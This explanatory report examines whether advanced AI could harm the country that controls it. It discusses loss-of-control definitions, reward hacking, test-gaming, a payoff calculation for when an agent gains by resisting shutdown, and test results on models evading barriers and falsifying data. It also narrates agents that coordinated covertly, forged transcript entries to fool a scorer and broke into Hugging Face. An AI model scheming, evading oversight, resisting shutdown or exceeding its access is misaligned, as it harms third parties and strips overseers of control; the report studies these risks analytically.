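# Could advanced AI harm the population of the country that controls it?

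## What would it mean for a country's own AI to harm its people?

Governments increasingly treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, useful for espionage, cyber operations, weapons and economic growth. Much of the worry about this is over what a rival state might do with such a system. The AI may also harm the population of the country that builds or commands it, and that country's government may or may not be able to stop the harm once it starts.

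In March 2025 a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked a US Senate committee what the government would do if a leading AI laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million computer programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*). Suppose the government signs a contract and sets the system to finding weak points in a rival's networks. A few months later the power fails in four of the country's own cities, and people die in hospitals and on the roads. An official may have ordered the blackout to break up a protest, the system may have mistaken a domestic grid for a foreign one, or it may have cut the power to keep engineers from shutting it down. The same number of people could die in each case, but officials would have very different options for responding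 the next morning.

The system in this story is an AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction between steps. It may also be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans in almost every field. A system might be able to cause the blackout without being superintelligent if it had strong hacking skills and access to the grid, though some writers think only a superintelligence could escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts guided, emphasizes what a system can access and what its operators permit it to do.

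### Owning the system, commanding its maker, and stopping it

"Controlling" an AI may mean owning the system, having legal authority over its developer, or having someone on the country's side who can correct or stop the system in practice. A state that owns, commands or has legal authority over an AI system and its developer is the controlling country, but it may still be unable to stop the system.

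Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build and own the leading American AI systems. The US government is a customer of these companies and also regulates them, though lawyers dispute to what extent.

Legal authority means the state can give a developer binding orders. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that no single comprehensive federal law governs the development or use of AI in the United States, but the executive branch has still found ways to exert control. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objects that the government's power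 to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would explicitly empower the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would order such a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

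Practical control is the ability to change or halt what the system does. In June 2026 the government had the authority to impose restrictions, and they worked because Anthropic could still cut off access to its own models. If Anthropic had lost that ability, it could not have carried out the order. A similar problem can arise even if no model escapes. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a Californian government report that proposes emergency powers to stop dangerous models concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. A government can therefore have legal authority over a developer, even a fully cooperative one, without practical control over the system.

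There is a smaller gap in control even when the AI works as intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that faithfully follows its developer's aims may give its users less control, since it may refuse instructions that conflict with its training. A ministry that rents a private company's AI is one such user.

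### An order, a fault or an escape

If an official ordered the blackout, the AI did what its operator wanted. The harm came from the official, and better control over the AI would only have made the order easier to carry out.

A malfunction can harm people without anyone intending it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases in the Netherlands in which AI wrongly flagged benefit applicants as fraudsters. The state's software hurt its own residents, with no suggestion that the software resisted its operators. Faults like this can do serious damage, and AI agents make them worse because people have fewer chances to step in before an error takes effect. But operators can still switch the system off once they notice the fault.

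The term "loss of control" refers to an escape, in which the AI acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Mitre described an extreme version to the senators, an AGI that has a reason to resist shutdown because it is pursuing its objectives.

Escape is the central question here because a government that sincerely wants to protect its people may be unable to. Courts, elections and police discipline can, at least in principle, remedy a harmful order, and testing and repair can remedy a fault, but none of these does much about a system that ignores its operators. An escape is also a loss for the officials in charge, unlike a blackout they ordered themselves. That gives even a callous government a reason for caution, which is why the danger could affect how rival states behave towards each other.

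Confusing the cases also leads people to misread the evidence. A long record of officials abusing obedient software would be very weak evidence about whether software will resist its operators, and a chatbot that invents a legal precedent is not starting to escape human control. Nor should escape be dismissed because most known AI failures are mundane. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the risk is small.

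These categories can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that a person might deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control, so an AI that was at first following orders could end up outside anyone's control. An ordinary fault can also lead to loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies methods from industrial safety engineering, stresses that a larger system could become dangerous even if every AI in it worked exactly as its makers trained it to. In all these cases, the useful test is whether the operators can still stop the system.

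That test also separates loss of control from misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and the goals its developers or operators intended. Uuk and colleagues treat a system that robustly shares its developer's aims as one the developer can control. A misaligned system is a hazard, but it too might remain under control if its safeguards, such as an off switch, are strong enough. Researchers dispute whether any safeguards would contain a highly capable system.

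### How bad does it have to be?

Official definitions of loss of control disagree about where it begins. On the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails already counts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, taken literally, covers much present-day misbehaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. One policy practitioner interviewed in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events, called the concept "poorly defined to date".

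Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to sort this out in their *Loss of Control Playbook*. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, and kept the 12 concrete enough to price. They then placed each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). The result is a scale with three degrees:

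- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In one real case, a coding AI wiped an entire production database although it had explicit instructions to make no changes.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people do contain it in the end. The example is "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
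- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent. The example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, and they don't use the term "loss of control" for anything below it. They took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. Of their 12 scenarios with a dollar estimate of damage, eight are bounded and four are strict.

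To draw the scale they converted money into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $550 trillion represents roughly the cost of extinction. Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the least costly of the scenarios priced, at around $30 billion, scores 71.

Some of the choices behind this arithmetic matter for a population. Stix and colleagues could not put a separate dollar figure on persistence, so they used the same figure for both axes of the chart. They also picked the highest threshold in the 2011 assessment. The same document set the threshold for a cyberattack on physical infrastructure at $100 million, so a blackout that cost $500 million would have counted as a national event there but only as a deviation on the Apollo scale. The Apollo threshold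 also leaves out deaths. The draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, as described by The News, would let the government block a model that threatens either more than $1 billion in damage or death or severe injury to more than 50 people. That kind of threshold is better for judging whether people get hurt.

Damage is also a late signal, because an AI could be beyond its operators' control for months before it harms anyone. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) instead grades the danger by warning signs, on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 means that worrying behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests, level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. A government can use this scale to identify a problem before any damage occurs, but it is less useful for estimating how bad the damage would get.

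Still, the Apollo degrees help show which kind of loss of control could harm a country's own people in particular. Strict loss of control would affect every population, without singling out the controlling country's. Stix and colleagues note that it could begin in a single country, which gives all the others a stake in what happens there. A bounded loss might stay within a region or a country. Harm to the controlling country that its rivals escape would almost certainly come from a bounded loss.

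### Control that people give away

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "active loss of control" for cases in which an AI system evades or disables the means people use to oversee it. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight. They hand decisions to AI because they trust it or because competitors have already done so, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check meaningfully.

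A country could passively lose control of its national grid if the operator lets an AI agent balance the load, the agent does it well, and the engineers who could run the network by hand retire over the next ten years. The state may own the system and have every legal power to switch it off, but doing so would black out the country. The state would then have lost practical control even though the AI never resisted anyone. Rivalry between states adds to the pressure, since an army that keeps a human in every decision may fear an opponent that does not. Passive loss of control can also make active loss of control easier, because people who no longer understand a system are less able to notice when it starts working against them.

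Most research on escape, including the review by Uuk and colleagues, leaves out the passive kind. Chin and colleagues think the field has a more basic problem, because it never defined the control it discusses losing. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control depends on whether people can still get what they set out to get, such as food, safety or a fair trial, and it need not be control over an AI. Humans can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, citizens lose some of their ability to obtain justice, even though the software that produced it has not taken control of anything.

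The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time and can come from AI far below superintelligence. The narrower meaning is more useful to a government that needs to know whether it can stop a particular system immediately. But they also insist that control is always relative to *who* has it, and at what level, which the narrower meaning tends to leave out. In the version of the blackout that an official ordered, the ministry was in control the whole time, but the people in the four cities were not.

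## Why would an AI act against the people it was built to serve?

In the version of the blackout where the AI cut the power to keep engineers from shutting it down, the ministry lost control along with the residents. No ministry would commission a system that does this. The usual explanation is that ordinary training might still produce one, by giving the AI a goal that nobody chose and that is easier to reach if nobody interferes.

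Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain in a few steps why an AI might act against the people it was built to serve. Developers can already observe some of these steps in today's systems, while others are predictions about systems that don't exist yet.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers shape a modern AI's goals through training, largely reinforcement learning, rather than writing them in line by line. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the result, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. Suppose engineers train an agent to run a power grid and score it by how few outages the monitoring software records. The agent can raise its score by preventing outages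 or by tampering with the software. Tampering would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure's designers wanted.

A clearer instruction may not solve this. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system can recognise what its designers really want and still follow the objective they gave it. They add that some AIs already knowingly break rules to gain reward.

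Even if the engineers found a score that no agent could cheat, they would know only what the agent does, not why. An agent that never causes an outage in training might be pursuing a reliable supply, normal readings on a dashboard, or the approval of whoever reviews its work. As long as the dashboard is accurate and the reviewers are attentive, all of these goals lead to the same actions and earn the same score, so the training process has no basis for favouring the right one. The agent's actions would reveal a misaligned goal only in conditions that training didn't include, such as a faulty sensor that reads normal while a hospital has no power.

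The engineers could test the agent by staging a faulty sensor, but a capable agent may notice the test. If failing would hinder the agent's goal, its best strategy is to behave well during the test and differently afterwards. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns of models that strategically appear aligned during development while optimising for something else, so that evaluators wrongly judge them safe. A test can also make an agent look less safe than it is, because an agent that thinks the scenario is a harmless exercise may be more careless than it would be on a real grid.

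An agent with an odd preference about dashboards might be only a nuisance, but it could also have a reason to resist its operators. That reason would come from an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other aim. Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for most purposes, and so is staying switched on. An agent that has been shut down can't keep the dashboard normal or the hospital supplied. Agents with very different final goals, including nearly correct ones, could therefore all have a reason to avoid shutdown.

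An AI could act against the people it serves without malice or consciousness. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison of such an AI to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. A chess program protects its queen without feeling anything about it, and an agent could protect its access to a server in the same way.

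The instrumental step is currently the weakest part of the argument. It identifies what would be useful to an agent. That predicts what the agent will do only if it plans far enough ahead to recognise the benefit and has no stronger reason to obey.

### When would resistance pay?

A toy calculation makes this more precise. An agent gets 1 for finishing its task and 0 if its operators stop it first, and there is a 0.3 probability that they will stop it. Complying is therefore worth 0.7 on average. The agent could instead disable its off switch in advance. This works with probability *p*, and then the agent finishes the task. If the attempt fails, the operators stop the agent and it loses a further amount *c*, which might represent retraining or the loss of future tasks. Resisting pays when

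*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* > 0.7

If resisting succeeds with probability 0.9, the inequality becomes 0.9 − 0.1*c* > 0.7, so the agent does better by resisting whenever *c* is below 2, which means a penalty of less than twice the value of the whole task. If resisting succeeds only half the time, the left side can't exceed 0.5 even when there is no penalty for failure, so the agent never does better by resisting.

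| Probability that resisting succeeds | Resisting pays if failure costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never pays |
| 0.7 | never pays |
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 29 |

The agent has the same goal in every row, but it complies when resistance has a poor chance of success and resists when the chance is good. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on that chance. Years of compliance from weak systems would be poor evidence of how a stronger system with the same goal would behave. Operators also have a reason to care about physical and digital security even if they believe their AI is well aligned, since each safeguard that lowers *p* makes resistance less attractive.

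An agent that expects its operators to leave it alone has little to gain from resisting them. If the chance of a stop were 0.05 instead of 0.3, complying would be worth 0.95, and resisting wouldn't be worthwhile even with a 0.9 chance of success.

This example assumes the agent must decide whether to resist before it knows if the operators will step in. Once they order it to stop, complying is worth 0 instead of 0.7, and an agent with only an even chance of success would resist if the penalty for failure were less than 1. The conclusion that resistance is never worthwhile therefore applies only to resisting in advance, and a shutdown order could provoke resistance from a system that had behaved well until then.

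The calculation also leaves out any weight the agent might give to obedience itself. If the agent counted resisting as a loss of 0.3 or more regardless of the outcome, resisting in advance wouldn't be worthwhile even if success were certain. Developers try to train something like this preference for obedience into their models, and tests can give some idea of how well they have succeeded.

### What models do in controlled tests

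Researchers can't observe an AI's goals directly, so they put it in a staged situation and record what it does. They need to separate willingness from ability, because an agent that can deceive its operators but doesn't is very different from one that tries and fails. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, examines when agents scheme voluntarily and, separately, whether they can scheme successfully with guidance from the experimenter.

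OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures on models' willingness to misbehave. It compares Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer on a system outside the assigned target. Solving the real problem was close to impossible. Breaking into the other system was easier, though it still took substantial effort, and a well-aligned model should have left it alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI built the test after its agents had broken into Hugging Face while working on similar problems.

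The other tests put more ordinary obstacles and temptations in front of the models:

| Staged situation | Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly impossible hacking task | Attacks an off-limits system | 55.4% | 0% |
| "Access denied" or a similar barrier during office work | Looks for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A second AI vetoes a command as unsafe | Retries or evades the veto | 5% | 0% |
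| A message board with improper instructions | Follows the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions | Causes harm such as an unauthorised transaction | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI ran these tests without the outside safeguards it uses in its products and deliberately made many of the tests difficult, so the rates don't measure how often the models misbehave in normal use. To get an estimate closer to real work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had both models redo the last step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one flagged attempt, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications, but it extracted a secret key and used it to read messages without asking.

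OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour of this kind to overeagerness and a habit of treating anything not explicitly forbidden as permitted. The monitor found no case in which either model was acting on a broader misaligned plan. This supports part of the theoretical argument, since models do treat barriers as obstacles to finishing a task, a small-scale version of an instrumental goal. But nothing in these tasks suggests that they were accumulating power for later use.

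Anthropic reported a similar pattern in its Mythos 5 model, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. It also reported that analysis of the model's internal workings indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which makes simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation. Anthropic later tested several models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model during testing. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

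Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it is much less likely than other recent models to overstep the limits it has been given. These are the developer's findings about its own product. The research organisation METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 before release, but it looked at whether the model would speed up AI research and did not attempt to assess its alignment.

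Outside tests of Astra's alignment were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects unrelated to the exercise, and in some runs it created fake identities to win the developers' trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such projects in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra nearly always obeyed a clear prohibition, but it didn't reliably infer one that a human professional would have taken for granted. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

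Apollo Research tested for deception in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Overeagerness is a less obvious explanation here than in the coding tasks, since false data doesn't help anyone complete a research project.

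### Do the models know that they are being tested?

The falling rates are less reassuring because the newer models are also better at recognising tests. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of this awareness and a testing period of only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

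OpenAI ran into the same problem in its simulation of staff tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI looked only at the tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that test awareness doesn't account for the whole improvement, but the check only covers awareness that a model puts into words.

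The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which reviewers used tools that read the model's internal states. They found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is a fair complaint. The audit results still have some value if the model merely becomes more polite when it suspects a test, but very little if that suspicion is what stops it from breaking out of its sandbox.

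Awareness of being tested could also make the results look worse than they should. AISI noted that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If Astra attacked other people's software only when it had correctly worked out that the software wasn't real, AISI's findings would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests. But AISI also pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits. A model that acts recklessly whenever it believes its environment is simulated is therefore dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong.

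Developers can also look for evidence in the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning gives monitors less information than its predecessors' did. It also found that Astra could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to, which shows that it has the ability but not that it would do so unprompted. These findings still weaken the case for relying on future tests, because a developer who can't trust the written reasoning has fewer ways to tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only because it is being tested.

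### Would a state's project be more dangerous?

Rendall and colleagues argue that rivalry between states would increase the danger, because ignoring safety is the faster way to AGI, racing encourages secrecy, and the most powerful systems are likely to come from states that want more international influence. There is no track record to check this against. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that states have played little part in developing advanced AI, in contrast to their role in nuclear weapons and space exploration.

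The evidence about secrecy mostly favours their argument. AISI, not OpenAI, designed the test in which Astra attacked unrelated software, and the warning against reading much into Astra's low rates of deception came from Apollo. An independent writer could question Anthropic's figures only because Anthropic had published them. Secrecy would make inadequate testing much harder to discover, though it wouldn't necessarily end outside testing, since a classified project could bring in testers with security clearance and AISI is itself part of a government.

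The point about haste is less convincing as a criticism of states in particular, because commercial competition already leaves little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and METR had ten working days with Opus 5.5. A government might do better. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers a single national project that controls so much of the available computing power that nobody else in the country could train a leading model. Such a project would have foreign competitors but no domestic ones. The same paper warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the existing arrangement does.

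A state's AI project would differ most from a commercial one in its power-seeking objectives. The standard argument assumes that an agent works out on its own that access and resources are useful. A military or intelligence agency might train it to obtain them by getting into foreign networks, staying there and avoiding detection. These skills would make the agent more likely to succeed if it resisted its operators. The agency would also have to do without some of the protections that companies add to their public models. For example, Anthropic's widely available Fable 5.2 blocks requests to write software exploits, according to Help Net Security, but an offensive cyber unit would want a model that writes them.

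A system trained for espionage wouldn't necessarily turn on its own side. Armies teach soldiers to use force and usually keep command of them, and officials would have good reason to want the system to obey. But training for obedience would have to work better than it does in commercial models, because a system that disobeyed would have greater skills and fewer restrictions than they do.

### Are instrumental goals a real motive?

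Some philosophers doubt that an AI would seek things like computing power just because they are useful for almost any goal. That claim is about all the goals an agent could conceivably have, and training doesn't pick goals at random. A system that wants only to finish today's task, within the limits it was given, has no use for computing power next year. It might prefer to stay switched on until the evening and not care what happens after that.

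The toy calculation suggests a partial reply. Its agent has a single modest task and no desire for power, but it still resists if its chance of success is high enough. The experiments suggest the same on a small scale, since models went around barriers in modest, short tasks. This doesn't establish that such an agent would go on to seize resources from a whole population. That would take a much more far-reaching goal, and how often training produces such goals is an unsettled empirical question. Rendall and colleagues accept that it is uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones. They quote a 2023 review of the evidence by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

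Critics also dispute how fast the danger would grow. Many accounts of AI escape assume an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems quickly produces a more capable one. Rendall and colleagues name "Against the singularity hypothesis", by the philosopher David Thorstad, as one of the strongest arguments against this idea. If Thorstad is right, the probability that resistance succeeds would rise gradually. For a time, it would be high enough that some systems would try but low enough that many attempts would fail visibly (one in five at a success rate of 0.8), and operators could learn from the failures. Slow growth would not reduce the eventual danger, though, and the probability could also rise without any gain in intelligence if people kept giving AI agents more access.

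Some object, more optimistically, that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is morally right and act accordingly. This would require intelligent beings to converge on the same moral truths, which philosophers dispute, and knowledge of those truths to be enough to motivate a machine trained to do something else. The political scientist James Fearon instead asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is, by hypothesis, beyond present conception. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also once hard to conceive of but were still dangerous. That shows only that an inconceivable threat might be real. A stronger answer is that an AI could resist without being superintelligent if it had a good chance of success against its particular operators, who may be careless.

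### Why not build systems that obey?

Engineers could presumably design these systems to accept correction. An agent whose main aim is to follow instructions, within limits it can't override, would have no reason to disable its off switch. Critics of the argument also point out that humans evolved their drive to dominate, and that an intelligent system wouldn't automatically have it.

The toy calculation shows why this could work. A fixed reluctance worth 0.3 was enough to rule out resisting in advance, however good the odds. But the reluctance has to grow with the stakes. If the task were worth 100 instead of 1, a reluctance of 0.3 would make almost no difference, and a system directing a war might well value its task that highly. Once the order to stop had arrived, the reluctance would also have to outweigh the entire value of the task. An absolute rule against resisting would avoid this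 problem, but developers who rely on training can't write one in. They can reward obedience, but, as before, obedience and the appearance of obedience earn the same score.

An obedient system could also harm the population, because it would black out a protest if its operators told it to. A system that refused would need values that can override its operators' wishes, and those values might be wrong in some other case.

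### Current models mostly comply

The simplest objection is that today's AI systems nearly always do what people ask. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search of about 481 million transcripts of its models at work, including many from training and testing. The search found four cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, not for every kind of misbehaviour, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four cases. Even so, a search this large would probably have found more cases if the models were commonly inclined to attack outside systems.

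Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone noticing. It treats misalignment that appears only in particular contexts as a separate problem. Among its limitations, it lists that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their dispositions might change suddenly as they get larger. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the estimate at "low".

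A record of compliance like this is strong evidence against the idea that many current models are waiting for a better opportunity to disobey. It is weaker evidence about models that have more access and a better chance of getting away with it, because a system that complies out of weakness would have produced the same transcripts as one that accepts correction. The cases in which models did not comply are more informative, since they show what kind of pressure was enough to make them disobey.

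## What have AI agents done against their operators' wishes so far?

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in what it thought was a closed environment. This is the most serious known case of agents acting against their operators' wishes, and the best documented, because OpenAI and outside investigators have published long accounts of it. The other incidents of 2026 did less damage, but several involved agents that nobody had asked to hack anything, and some of those reached government websites in Australia and the United States.

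### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, the agent is told about a software flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof that the hack worked. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

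Many of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents later discussed with each other.

The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. On 8 May an agent needed some online files that it couldn't reach, and it tried to get out through the internal server that agents download software from. On 12 May another agent left a note on that server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had used tips from the board to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around the same time.

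In late June, agents working on ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call traced the activity to the test and said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI then discovered the unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers handling incidents still didn't understand that the agents had been talking to each other.

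The agents had a new message board by the following evening. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the records at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It appointed "recruiters" to persuade other agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises but give the group useful information.

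Most of this effort went into cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. They didn't submit them, because they expected the scoring software to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that check worked. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the exercises, but METR thinks that was a lesser motive, since many agents were already confident that their exercises had no solution.

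On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next day an agent discovered that a specially made dataset could make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data. Agents dropped their other projects and joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. In less than 13 hours they went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the shared project. At least one agent refused.

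Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, nine days after the main attack began, OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible, and only because other agents had set off an alarm by breaking into OpenAI's systems. These agents ran on a different internal model. They had found keys that the earlier agents left behind and used them to become administrators of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

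OpenAI stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It could stop the agents within days of finding out, so its main problem for most of July was that it didn't know what they were doing. The known damage is stolen code, data and credentials, which is far below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues start using the term "loss of control". On their scale the incident is only a deviation. Deviations are supposed to be easy to contain, but repeated warnings didn't stop this one.

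### Were the agents hiding from people?

Agents that try to hide their actions from people are more worrying than agents that only pursue a better score. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its records showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the faked entries METR found were small tests of the technique. The agents' written reasoning about tampering was always about fooling the automated scorer, and OpenAI also found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. But a human reviewer would rely on the same transcripts, so the technique could deceive people too.

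METR's investigation had serious limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI. The two organisations agreed on the questions, but OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that it noted any important removals. The team had far too much material to read, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents doing the analysis were misleading it. The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to answer both questions after future incidents, work that could take weeks or months.

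### Other escapes during hacking tests

Some of Anthropic's agents also left their tests, as OpenAI's had. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an internal model, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests. The earliest test was in April. In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which then ran on 15 systems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found a fourth break-in by September.

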